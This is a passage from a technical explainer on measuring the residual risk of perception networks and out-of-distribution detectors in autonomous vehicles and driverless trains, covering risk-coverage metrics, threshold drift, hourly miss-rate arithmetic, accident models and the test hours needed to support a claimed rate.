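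The results are a best case because Henriksson and colleagues varied the threshold for each image, between the smallest and largest distance in that image, which they say isn't feasible in a moving vehicle. With one fixed threshold, the risk and coverage would vary from image to image. They also stress that rejecting a prediction doesn't remove the danger, and that the vehicle should proceed with caution.

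On several test sets, PSPNet's risk rose as rejection became stricter, because the detector removed correct pixels before wrong ones. A developer should therefore check the whole curve before assuming that a stricter threshold is safer.

### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Researchers often reduce the risk-coverage curve to the area under it, AURC, where lower is better. For a safety case, AURC has the same problem as AUROC. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), it estimates the expected risk when the target coverage is drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 100 per cent. A vehicle that can tolerate 36 false alarm frames an hour needs a coverage of about 99.9 per cent, so its risk at 30 per cent coverage is irrelevant.

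In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that AURC gives too much weight to high-confidence errors. In a test of 10,000 images, moving one error from the middle of the confidence ranking to the top multiplies its contribution to AURC by about 14. In one of their CIFAR-10 examples, a network made 446 errors, but four very confident ones dominated the curve up to a coverage of about 27 per cent. The images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC partly measured label quality.

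AUGRC is the area under a curve that plots generalised risk instead of selective risk. Generalised risk is the share of all cases that are both wrong and accepted. In the invented test it is 20 / 1,200, or 1.7 per cent, which is also the residual hazard in its simplest version. Moving an error from the middle of the confidence ranking to the top only doubles its contribution to AUGRC. Switching to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets.

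AUGRC is better for comparing methods, but it still averages over thresholds. Traub and colleagues distinguish comparing methods from evaluating an application, which they recommend doing at the application's own threshold. At 99.9 per cent coverage, every accepted error counts the same, whether the network was very or only fairly confident, so neither area describes performance at that point.

*UtilityBench* (2026), a paper on language models, proves that AURC can't separate two systems whose errors have the same ranks but different consequences. On the road, two systems could have the same AURC even if one is confidently wrong about a pedestrian and the other about a parked car. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* extends AURC to detectors with two thresholds, one for likely errors and one for unfamiliar inputs. It takes the lowest risk that any pair of thresholds achieves at each coverage,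 so the result is an optimistic bound for a vehicle, which uses a single pair chosen in advance.

It is more useful to check whether a frozen threshold achieves its target risk. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) does this for language models. It tunes the threshold to a target risk, measures the risk on test data, and averages the absolute gap between the two over a range of targets. A safety case needs the signed gap at its own target, because the absolute gap doesn't show whether the measured risk is above the target, which is a failure, or below it, which leaves a margin.

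### When the operating point moves

A frozen threshold doesn't keep the error rates constant. Suppose ID scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 3.09 gives a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. If a wet lens raises every score by 0.5, the rate rises to 0.48 per cent, and false alarm frames rise from 36 an hour to 173. The same shift has a proportionally larger effect on a stricter threshold: one set to give one false alarm frame in 10 hours would give about one an hour.

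A downward shift in scores is harder to notice. Suppose scores for unfamiliar objects average 4, with the same spread, and a new camera lowers all scores by 0.5. False alarms drop from 36 to 6 frames an hour, which looks like an improvement, but the miss rate per frame rises from 18 to 34 per cent.

An average false alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate in bad weather. If the rate is 0.05 per cent in clear weather and 1 per cent in fog, and 5 per cent of driving takes place in fog, the overall rate is just under 0.1 per cent. The vehicle meets its budget over the year but has 360 false alarm frames in every hour of fog. A developer should therefore state the rate for each condition and check that the rate in the worst condition in which the vehicle may drive is within the budget.

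Henriksson and colleagues attribute much of the change between their datasets to camera position and labelling. Some BDD100K cameras don't face straight ahead, and A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does. Poor results on a new dataset can therefore come from different labels as well as different roads, and a developer has to rule out the labels as a cause before moving the threshold.

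Updating the perception network can also change the detector. Henriksson, like Cheng and colleagues, found that OOD detectors' performance varied with the stage of training. Shafaei and colleagues found that several detectors worked better with an older type of network than with a newer, more accurate image classifier. Higher network accuracy after an update is therefore no evidence that the detector still works as before.

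| Change | What to re-measure |
|---|---|
| New season, weather or region | False alarm rate in that condition, and misses on unfamiliar objects recorded in it |
| New camera, mounting position or image processing | ID scores and threshold, then misses |
| Retrained network, detector uses its activations or outputs | Refit the detector, set a new threshold, then measure misses |
| Retrained network, detector uses only the raw image | Missed hazardous errors, because the network now errs on different inputs |
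| New confidence threshold for the network's boxes | Share of objects with a box, false alarms and misses |

Logs from vehicles on the road can reveal part of this drift. When relevant objects are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so the number of alarms per hour is a good estimate of the false alarm rate. Misses don't appear in an alarm log, so to find them the developer has to search recordings without alarms or repeat the test with unfamiliar objects. The repeated test can't include any objects used to set the new threshold.

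## Converting miss probabilities into missed hazardous errors per hour

A miss rate measured at a frozen threshold is a share of test cases, whereas an acceptance criterion is often a rate per hour. Three factors connect the two:

missed hazardous errors per hour = encounters per hour × P(hazardous error in an encounter) × P(no alarm in time, given that error)

The example vehicle meets a relevant unfamiliar object once every 50 hours, or 0.02 times an hour. Suppose its network makes a hazardous error in 30 per cent of these encounters, and the detector raises no alarm in time for 5 per cent of those errors. The rate of missed hazardous errors is then 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0003 an hour, or one in about 3,300 hours. If the detector instead missed 50.92 per cent, as ODIN did with the SVHN house numbers, the rate would be about 0.003 an hour, or one in about 330 hours.

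The first factor has to come from full driving recordings, because alarm logs leave out misses. The product of the other two factors is the probability that an encounter contains a hazardous error without a timely alarm. This is the simplest version of the residual hazard, with encounters as the cases. Guerin and colleagues define residual hazard for the network and its monitor together, so it can change when either changes.

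### Why the monitor has to be tested on the network's errors

An OOD test measures the share of all unfamiliar objects that raise no alarm, including those the network handles correctly, but the formula needs the share among the network's errors. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters with unfamiliar objects, the network makes a hazardous error in 300 and the detector raises no alarm in 50. The detector's miss rate is 5 per cent, but the hourly rate of missed hazardous errors depends on how many of those 50 encounters are also among the 300.

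| Silent encounters that are also errors | No alarm, given an error | Missed hazardous errors per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 0 |
| 15 of 50 | 5% | 0.0003 |
| 50 of 50 | 16.7% | 0.001 |

The middle row assumes that the two components fail independently. The bottom row, the worst case, equals encounters per hour times the general miss rate (0.02 × 0.05). A developer who has only an OOD miss rate can use this product as a cautious upper limit if the test counted encounters and its objects represent those on the road.

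The network's errors and the detector's misses are unlikely to be independent, because many detectors compute their score from the network's own hidden layers. If a white trailer against a bright sky produces the same activations as empty sky, the network reports no object and the detector gives a normal score. A detector that uses the raw image avoids this problem, but darkness or a dirty lens can still affect both the network and the detector.

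Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) explain in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* that a monitor's coverage, the share of hazardous situations it detects and resolves, depends on which errors the network makes. A developer therefore can't assume that coverage will stay the same when the network changes. They call it an "illusory" solution to measure coverage once and keep using that figure, multiplying (1 − coverage) by the rate of hazardous situations.

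A better network can make the vehicle less safe. In an invented example, the monitor catches 99 per cent of type A errors and 20 per cent of type B errors.

| Per 100,000 hours | Type A errors | Type B errors | Coverage | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 90 | 10 | 91% | 8.9 |
| After retraining | 10 | 12 | 56% | 9.7 |

Retraining removes more than three quarters of the errors but increases the number the detector misses. A developer who still assumed the old coverage of 91 per cent would expect only two missed errors.

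Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in a driving simulator. One network drove the car, and a monitor used a lidar sensor to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. They saved the network at several stages of training and let each version drive the same scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed the runs to see which crashes the monitor would have prevented. Further training could reduce the monitor's coverage, and in some cases it made the network safer on its own but the car with its monitor less safe. The car was primitive and its training incomplete, so the experiment shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is. The monitor had its own sensor, so using separate sensors doesn't rule the effect out.

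### From frames to encounters

Suppose a detector misses 30 per cent of the frames that show an unfamiliar object, and the vehicle has ten frames in which to react. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If the detector either catches an object in every frame or misses it in every frame, the probability is 30 per cent, about 50,000 times higher.

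Misses can also be partly correlated across frames. Suppose the detector never responds to 5 per cent of objects, and misses each frame of the others independently with a probability of 26.3 per cent. The miss rate per frame is still 30 per cent, but the probability of missing a whole encounter is 5 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from the objects to which the detector never responds, so more frames of the same object would hardly reduce it.

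Neighbouring frames look so alike that treating them as independent greatly underestimates the miss rate per encounter for most detectors. The developer can measure that rate directly, without modelling the dependence, by counting the test objects that got no alarm in time.

The error rate depends on whether one counts frames or misses, as *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) shows. Oboril and colleagues ran a lidar object detection network on 1.4 hours of recordings from the Lyft dataset and found three misses, lasting 17 frames in total, that could have led to a severe collision. Counting frames gives 12.1 errors an hour (the paper prints "errors/second", which doesn't fit its own figures), while counting misses gives 2.1. They counted frames and got one collision every 0.4 hours. The same calculation with three misses gives one every 2.3 hours. They acknowledge that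 they treated each frame as a new situation, and that one miss of 500 frames is very different from 100 misses of five frames.

### Several alarm frames and the time left to brake

A developer may require several alarm frames before the fallback starts, so that the system does not react to a single odd frame. If frames are independent and the miss rate is 30 per cent per frame, the rate of missed hazardous errors depends considerably on the rule chosen.

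| Rule | Encounters missed in ten frames |
|---|---|
| Any one alarm frame | 0.0006% |
| Any three alarm frames | 0.16% |
| Three alarm frames in a row | 14% |

If frames fail together, all three rules miss 30 per cent.

Clustering also affects how much the rule reduces interventions from false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the example vehicle has 36 false alarm frames an hour. If they are independent, three in a row occur about once in 28,000 hours. If they come in bursts of ten, there are 3.6 bursts an hour and each one satisfies the rule, so requiring three in a row prevents no interventions. A developer should therefore test the complete rule on continuous recordings, for both false alarms and misses.

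An alarm also has to leave enough road for braking. The time available for raising it is

time visible − delay before braking − speed / (2 × deceleration)

The last term is the braking distance divided by the speed. The example vehicle sees an object for 3 seconds before reaching it. Suppose the vehicle needs 0.6 seconds to start braking and then slows at 7 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Road covered in 3 seconds | Road needed to react and stop | Frames left for the alarm |
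|---|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 30 m | 13 m | 17 |
| 72 km/h | 60 m | 41 m | 10 |
| 130 km/h | 108 m | 115 m | None |

At 72 km/h, a detector that misses the first ten frames and flags the other 20 has a per-frame recall of 67 per cent, but its alarm comes too late to avoid the collision. At 130 km/h, even an alarm in the first frame would come too late for the vehicle to stop, although braking would still reduce the impact speed. Waiting for three flagged frames in a row delays the alarm by at least another 0.2 seconds.

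Terrosi and colleagues included this limit in their test. They allowed the monitor to brake only in the last 2 seconds before each recorded crash, a window they based on the car's top speed of 50 km/h, its reaction time and its braking distance. They credited the monitor only if the car then avoided the crash.

### Errors on familiar objects

The rate of 0.0003 excludes the network's errors on familiar objects, which an OOD detector mostly misses. Suppose the vehicle has 100 relevant encounters with familiar objects an hour, the network makes a hazardous error in one of 10,000 such encounters, and the detector misses 90 per cent of those errors. That adds 0.009 missed hazardous errors per hour.

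| Objects | Encounters per hour | Hazardous error | No alarm, given an error | Missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |
| Familiar | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Total | | | | 0.0093 |

Familiar objects contribute thirty times as many missed hazardous errors as unfamiliar ones. An OOD detector that caught every unfamiliar object would therefore lower the total by only 3 per cent, while halving the network's error rate on familiar objects would lower it by 48 per cent. A research team could report a large improvement in its OOD score even though the vehicle's total barely changed.

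The result depends on the invented error rate. With the other factors unchanged, the two rows would be equal if the network made a hazardous error in about one of every 300,000 encounters with familiar objects. Below that rate, unfamiliar objects would account for most of the missed hazardous errors, and a better OOD detector would be worth more. A developer needs at least a rough estimate of both rows before deciding what to improve.

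### The Intel and City University model

Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, go one step further, from overlooked hazards to accidents. The researchers, from Intel and City, University of London, describe driving as a random movement between six states:

- normal driving
- a false hazard, which the vehicle reports although none exists
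- a hazard that the vehicle perceives at once
- an overlooked hazard
- a hazard that the vehicle perceives late
- an accident, which ends the simulated drive

They took the timing of hazards from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways, using only speeds of 100 to 130 km/h. A hazard begins when the time to collision with the car ahead falls below 5 seconds, allowing for the front car braking and the rear one accelerating. Their target is at most one severe accident per 100,000 hours, which they take as the performance of a human driver.

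If the vehicle overlooks one hazard in 10,000, the model gives an accident probability of almost 2 per cent over 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of non-stop driving. The main inputs allow a check by hand:

1. The average gap between hazards is 18.2 seconds and the average hazard lasts 4.2 seconds, so one cycle takes 22.4 seconds and there are about 160 hazards an hour.
2. In 9,100 hours the vehicle meets about 1.46 million hazards and overlooks 146.
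3. An overlooked hazard leads straight to an accident with a probability of 0.00001. In 99 per cent of cases the vehicle perceives it late, and an accident then follows with a probability of 0.0001. Together these give 0.000109.
4. The expected number of accidents is 146 × 0.000109 = 0.016, or a probability of about 1.6 per cent.

This agrees reasonably well with the published figure. At the target rate, the probability over the same period would be about 9 per cent, so the simulated vehicle comfortably meets the target. It would have an accident about once in 50 to 60 million kilometres. Popov and colleagues still call its safety modest, because human drivers cover hundreds of millions of kilometres between fatal accidents.

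The inputs differ greatly in how well the data support them.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between hazards | 18.2 seconds | Measured in highD |
| Duration of a hazard | 4.2 seconds | Measured in highD |
| Time a hazard stays overlooked | 0.8 to 3.2 seconds | Assumed range, guided by misses in Lyft |
| Hazards overlooked | 1 in 10,000 | Assumed |
| Accident before late perception | 1 in 100,000 | Assumed |
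| Accident after late perception | 1 in 10,000 | Assumed |

The assumed share of overlooked hazards is a hundred times lower than an earlier estimate of 1 in 100, which the researchers cite. At 1 in 100, the hand calculation gives an accident probability of about 80 per cent. The result depends just as much on the assumed accident probabilities. If one late perception in 1,000 led to an accident, the result for the original miss rate would be about 14 per cent, above the target.

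In the study, the time for which a hazard stayed overlooked had no visible effect on safety, even when the researchers made it ten times longer. This finding could mislead a detector's developer, because it follows from how the researchers modelled accidents. They gave each overlooked hazard a fixed probability of causing an accident, regardless of how long it stayed overlooked. The finding is therefore not evidence that late alarms are harmless.

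The paper's "safety monitors" check the planner's decisions and are meant to ensure a safe response to hazards that the vehicle has already perceived, so they aren't OOD detectors. In the model, an OOD detector would reduce the share of overlooked hazards. For example, if the network overlooked one hazard in 1,000 and the detector failed to flag a tenth of those, the share would be 1 in 10,000.

When failures of the planning monitors led to an accident for one correctly perceived hazard in a million, the accident probability over 9,100 hours exceeded 80 per cent. As with familiar objects, this is because the tiny probability applies to 1.46 million hazards, while the larger probability applies to only 146.

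In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) extended the model to eight driving states, defined by whether the car is fast or slow, at an intersection or between intersections, and braking or not. With the same probability of overlooking a hazard, fast driving between intersections contributed more serious accidents than fast driving through them. At low speed, intersections contributed more minor accidents than the roads between them. The factors in the hourly rate therefore need separate estimates for each main driving condition, as does the false alarm rate.

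According to the 2025 paper, such models are more useful early in development, for deciding how much failure to allow each subsystem. Once a fleet has driven enough to establish its accident rate directly, putting the same data through the model would give a less certain answer than the direct estimate.

### Two accident probabilities for the same kind of hazard

Oboril and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2022 model, used highD for a simpler derivation:

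collisions per hour = severe perception misses per hour × share of time in a dangerous situation

They also count a car ahead as dangerously close when the time to collision is below 5 seconds. Across three speed ranges, the vehicle spends an average of 19.9 per cent of its time in dangerous situations. To keep to one collision per 100,000 hours, it may therefore have only one severe miss per 20,000 hours, or 0.00005 per hour.

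Oboril and colleagues' formula assumes that every severe miss in a dangerous situation causes a collision. The Intel and City model assumes that about one overlooked hazard in 9,000 does. At the same target, the formula allows one miss in a dangerous situation per 100,000 hours, while the Intel and City model allows one about every 11 hours. Their requirements for perception differ by a factor of about 9,000, although the two papers came out in the same year and used the same motorway recordings.

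The first assumption is too strict for short misses, because a network that loses a car for a single frame will rarely cause a collision. The second has little support for misses that last until it is too late to brake. Using a rate of missed hazardous errors avoids part of this problem, because the developer can count as hazardous only the misses that outlast the time available for braking. But if the acceptance criterion is a number of accidents, the developer still has to justify the share of missed errors it assumes will lead to an accident.

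Oboril and colleagues also treat perception errors and dangerous situations as independent. The Intel and City paper warns that a hazardous environment may be especially difficult for perception. If heavy rain makes both perception errors and dangerous situations more likely, multiplying their averages gives a rate that is too low.

### Obstacle detection on railways

Driverless trains pose the same problem because they must detect obstacles on the track and brake in time. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) derives an hourly rate for freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. Its limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour for the system reporting a clear track when an obstacle is present.

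Each detection module contains two image classifiers, a neural network and a conventional program, and reports an obstacle if either classifier does. If each misses 4 per cent of obstacles, independently of the other, the module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of them. With two obstacles or cases of degraded sensor data a day, the module's miss rate is 2/24 × 0.0016, or about 0.00013 an hour. The paper gives 0.00006, which isn't the product of its own factors, but both figures are far above the limit.

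Gleirscher and colleagues then combine three modules and brake the train unless all three agree. The rate falls to

2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour

This is about 300 times better than the limit, even though each classifier misses one obstacle in 25. The whole improvement depends on the six classifiers failing independently. To stay within the limit, all six may miss the same obstacle no more than about once in every 800,000 obstacles. If one obstacle in 1,000 were so dark or so small that none of them could recognise it, the rate would be 0.00008 an hour, more than 800 times the limit.

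They recognise that independence needs evidence and propose a test. For each image, an algorithm identifies the pixels that led each classifier to its result, and a statistical test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. This could reveal classifiers that work in similar ways, but two classifiers can rely on different parts of an obstacle and still both miss it at dusk. Counting how often both miss the same obstacle would test the assumption more directly, although joint misses may be too rare to count. The hourly rate also leaves out false alarms, and in this design a false alarm from any of the six classifiers can stop the train.

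Tagiew (2023), in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, proposes a performance metric that should also help predict how many accidents a given perception system would have in a given operating domain. The proposal is preliminary, and Tagiew asks experts for data. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) considers how to measure the performance of the human drivers against whom such systems must be compared. An error probability measures how often a driver fails at the task, and the distance to the obstacle at detection is the length of track left for braking. A road vehicle's developer needs both kinds of information.

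### Dividing the vehicle's budget

The calculation also works in reverse, from a limit for the whole vehicle to a requirement for the detector. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), one approval criterion requires the failure rates of perception, planning and actuation to total less than the target for the vehicle. A perception failure counts towards this total only if it could lead to unsafe behaviour.

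*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) derives a limit for perception from the human driving rate of about one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. It multiplies this rate by a factor between 1/20 and 1/1,000 to account for perception's share of the total risk and the extra safety expected from automation. The resulting limit is one fatal accident per 5 billion to 250 billion kilometres.

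For the example vehicle, an invented division could look like this:

1. The vehicle may have one severe accident per 100,000 hours, or 0.00001 an hour.
2. Missed hazardous errors get 40 per cent of this, or 0.000004 an hour. The rest covers planning, actuation, hardware faults and unnecessary braking.
3. If one missed hazardous error in 50 ends in a severe accident, the vehicle may have 0.0002 missed hazardous errors an hour.
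4. Unfamiliar and familiar objects each get half, or 0.0001 an hour.

The vehicle's current total of 0.0093 missed hazardous errors an hour is about 46 times the limit. For unfamiliar objects, the network makes 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 hazardous errors an hour, so the detector may miss at most 1.7 per cent of them instead of 5. That target is demanding, but it at least concerns the kind of object the detector was built for.

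For familiar objects, the network makes 0.01 hazardous errors an hour, and the detector would have to catch 99 per cent of them instead of 10. An OOD detector is the wrong tool for this. The developer could reduce the network's errors to a tenth and add a monitor that compares the camera with another sensor. If the detector and this monitor together missed only 10 per cent of the remaining errors, the rate would be 100 × 0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 an hour, which meets the limit. The developer would have to measure that 10 per cent on the improved network's errors with both running, because multiplying their separate miss rates would again assume independence.

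The third step is the weakest, because no general figure exists for the share of missed errors that end in a severe accident. If the share were one in five, the permitted rate would be ten times lower. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calls for special attention to cases where perception misses an object altogether, since the vehicle may then hit it at full speed. It also requires developers to quantify how uncertain their estimates are, because estimating the failure rate of a reliable component takes a lot of data.

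False alarms need a separate budget. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developer has to repeat the derivation for each kind of hazardous behaviour. It builds on an ISO 21448 example in which an automatic emergency braking system may brake without cause no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The developer calculates the average distance between such collisions by dividing the total distance driven in a year by the number of collisions. This limit is cautious because most unnecessary braking doesn't lead to a collision.

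Suppose the statistics gave one rear-end collision per million kilometres, and the example vehicle averaged 50 km/h. It could then brake without cause once every 20,000 hours. If every flagged frame triggered hard braking, the earlier false alarm budget of one frame every 10 hours would allow 2,000 times as many interventions. The developer would have to choose a milder fallback or require more evidence before braking hard. Waiting for more evidence leaves less time to stop, so the developer would have to remeasure the share of hazardous errors without a timely alarm.

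## How much test evidence a claimed rate needs

The example vehicle's rate of 0.0003 missed hazardous errors an hour came from invented probabilities. A real developer has to estimate the rate from the misses counted over a limited number of test hours, and a test with no misses doesn't prove that the rate is zero.

### A test without a miss

If missed hazardous errors occur independently and at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). This drops to 5 per cent when λ*T* is almost exactly 3. After *T* hours without a miss, the developer can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that

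rate < 3 / *T*

An annex of ISO 21448 uses the same formula with distance in place of time, as Betschinske and colleagues explain. The table assumes a test fleet of 20 vehicles that each drive 2,000 hours a year.

| Claimed limit per hour | Hours without an event | Time for 20 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 missed hazardous errors | 10,000 | 3 months |
| 0.0001 missed hazardous errors | 30,000 | 9 months |
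| 0.00001 severe accidents | 300,000 | 7.5 years |

The 95 per cent describes the test procedure. If the true rate were at or above the limit, at most one such test in 20 would end without a miss. The probability that this particular vehicle meets the limit also depends on what was known before the test, so it need not be 95 per cent.

A vehicle that meets the limit can easily fail the test. If its true miss rate is half the limit, the expected number of misses is 1.5, and the chance of none is only 22 per cent. Even at a tenth of the limit, the vehicle would fail about one test in four.

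The formula also holds only if the search of the recordings finds every miss. If it finds only 80 per cent of them, the required test time rises from 10,000 hours to 12,500.

### Tests in which some misses occur

With *k* misses, the upper bound is the rate at which *k* or fewer misses would have a probability of 5 per cent:

sum from *i* = 0 to *k* of e^(−λ*T*) × (λ*T*)^*i* / *i*! = 0.05

| Misses in the test | 95 per cent upper bound | Hours needed to show 0.0003 an hour |
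|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 / *T* | 10,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 / *T* | 15,800 |
| 2 | 6.30 / *T* | 21,000 |
| 5 | 10.51 / *T* | 35,000 |
| 10 | 16.96 / *T* | 56,500 |

A good vehicle is more likely to pass a longer test that allows some misses. At half the permitted rate, it would have about a 76 per cent chance of passing the 56,500-hour test, compared with 22 per cent for the shorter test that allows none.

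The developer has to choose the row before the test starts. Suppose the developer plans to drive 10,000 hours without a miss, has one miss, and then continues to 15,800 hours to use the second row. A vehicle exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5 to about 7.6 per cent. Betschinske and colleagues rule out such extensions for this reason. They say that, depending on how severe the event was, the developer must modify the system and begin a new test.

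Hours logged before a modification also no longer count, because they come from a different system. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) limits its results to the period between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment.

### Constant rates and independent events

Neither assumption behind the formula holds exactly on the road. The rate changes with weather, traffic and place, so the bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Ten thousand hours of summer driving, for example, don't bound the rate in snow. Misses also come in clusters, since glare from a low sun can make the camera miss several objects on the same evening.

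Salako and Muhammad examined claims about a runtime monitor whose errors may be linked. They used conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence before the test supports, then calculates the lowest confidence in the claim that any starting beliefs consistent with them would give after the test. In one calculation, they let the chance of an error depend on the previous outcome and gave the assessor some doubt that decisions are independent. As the error-free run grew longer, the worst-case confidence rose at first but later fell towards zero, because a long error-free run can come from a bad monitor in a long stretch of easy driving as well as from a good monitor. Assuming independence gave the most optimistic result.

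They also calculated the effect of a single error. In their example, the assessor is initially 90 per cent confident that the monitor makes no more than about one error in 9 billion decisions. The monitor then makes an error after about 900 billion decisions without one. If the log records whether it was a missed alarm or a false alarm, the assessor needs about 10 trillion further error-free decisions to regain 95 per cent confidence. If the log records only that an error occurred, the calculated requirement is about a thousandth of that. Because the less detailed log makes the monitor look easier to prove safe, a developer should count missed alarms and false alarms separately. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor makes errors of only one type, no amount of further driving restores the confidence.

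These figures are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad don't convert them into hourly rates. The worst-case starting beliefs are also more pessimistic than those most engineers would hold.

### The mileage argument

The best-known version of this arithmetic is in *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred vehicles running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that test driving alone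 can't demonstrate safety with respect to deaths and injuries.

The time needed depends on the size of the fleet. Ten thousand vehicles would cover 275 million miles in about 46 days, but a developer with that many vehicles on the road has already exposed the public to the risk it is trying to measure.

Missed hazardous errors are easier to bound because a vehicle is allowed more of them. Driving 275 million miles at 25 miles an hour takes 11 million hours, whereas showing that the example vehicle meets its limit of 0.0001 missed errors an hour for unfamiliar objects takes 30,000 hours. This approach assumes that one missed error in 50 ends in a severe accident, which the 30,000 hours don't test.

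Evidence from before the road test can support part of the claim. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock's reasoning considers only a car's accident-free miles, although any developer would take precautions that justify some confidence before the test. It still concedes that strong claims are hard to prove.

### Testing the factors separately

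A developer can also bound each part of the hourly rate separately. To show that the detector's probability of missing an encounter is below *p*, a developer needs *n* independent encounters without a miss, where (1 − *p*)^*n* is at most 0.05. For a miss rate below 5 per cent, *n* is 59. The example vehicle has one encounter every 50 hours, so it would need about 2,950 hours on the road to collect that many. A team could stage them on a test track in a few weeks.

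If the claim concerns the share of the network's hazardous errors that get no alarm, only encounters in which the network makes such an error count as evidence. It makes one in 30 per cent of encounters, so collecting 59 errors takes about 197 encounters, or 9,800 hours of driving. That is about the same as the 10,000 hours needed to test the whole rate directly. Splitting the rate therefore reduces the driving needed only if some of the evidence comes from outside the road test.

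Suppose the developer counts 100 relevant encounters in 5,000 hours of recordings from ordinary cars. The estimated rate is 0.02 encounters an hour, with an upper bound of 0.0243 at 97.5 per cent confidence. At that upper bound, the rate of hazardous errors without a timely alarm stays below 0.0003 an hour if they occur in at most 1.2 per cent of encounters. Showing this at 97.5 per cent confidence takes about 300 staged encounters with no such error. Together, the two bounds support the hourly claim with at least 95 per cent confidence, and the recordings take half the hours of the direct test.

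The confidence is 95 per cent because the chances of error add up. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, give the rule: if two bounds fail with probabilities of at most α₁ and α₂, both hold with a confidence of at least

1 − (α₁ + α₂)

Two bounds that each have 95 per cent confidence hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence, and three hold together with at least 85 per cent. If two bounds have confidence 1 − α₁ and 1 − α₂ and come from independent data, their joint confidence is at least 1 − α₁ − α₂ + α₁α₂. For two 95 per cent bounds this is 90.25 per cent, a gain of only 0.25 percentage points.

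The rule is more cautious than necessary in the common case where the developer fixes both limits before either test. A system that exceeds the overall limit must then exceed at least one of the two, so its chance of passing both tests is no more than the larger of α₁ and α₂. In the example above, the second limit depends on the result of the first test, so the sum applies.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculated how much test data is needed to show that a car braking for stationary objects stays within a limit of one collision per million kilometres. They split this limit into two requirements, fewer than one object per 1,000 kilometres and a miss probability below 0.001. If both true values are half their limits, 15,922 detection samples and 26,498 kilometres of road data give each test at least an 80 per cent chance of passing, at an overall confidence of 90 per cent. A direct test at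 the same confidence would need 2.3 million kilometres without a collision.

The split has drawbacks. Staged encounters don't show how often such objects appear, and they support the claim only if the network and detector respond to them as they would on the road. Data from an older vehicle have a similar problem. Betschinske and colleagues describe a split for automatic emergency braking, in which the developer bounds the frequency of false collision predictions and then the share of them that trigger the brakes. Recordings from earlier systems could supply the second figure, but the developer would have to show that the false predictions on those recordings have the same distribution as those in the new vehicle. Betschinske and colleagues know of no finished method for showing this. They reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving and found none that could fully replace it.

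Multiplying estimates without bounds is easier but proves much less. Salvi and colleagues multiply a misperception rate of 0.23 by the frequency of a dangerous situation, 0.0022, and by an assumed crash probability of 1. They report the result, 0.00051, without a unit or interval. The frequency is the distance covered in one frame divided by 500 metres, so the result is a rate per frame. At 10 frames a second, that is about 18 crashes an hour.

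### Frames, encounters and drives

The figure of 59 applies to independent encounters. The example vehicle records 30 frames of each object, so two pallets provide 60 frames. A developer who counted those frames as 60 independent trials could claim a miss rate below 5 per cent after testing only two objects.

Statisticians describe the loss with an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry the same information:

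effective sample size = frames / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between the detector's results on two frames of the same encounter. For 3,000 frames from 100 encounters, the effective sample size is 3,000 if ρ is 0, about 194 if ρ is 0.5, and 100 if ρ is 1. If the detector misses nothing, the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.1 per cent with 3,000 independent trials and 3 per cent with 100.

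Counting decisions instead of camera samples helps only partly. Salako and Muhammad use one decision of the monitor as their unit, but say that successive decisions may still be linked, so independence is at best approximate. Vaicenavicius and colleagues don't need to know how the frames within an approach are linked, because a detector can't miss every frame of an approach more often than it misses the frame at any one distance. If the developer fixes that distance in advance and takes one frame from each approach, the miss rate for those frames is an upper limit on the miss rate for whole approaches. The limit is loose if the detector tends to miss different frames from one object to the next.

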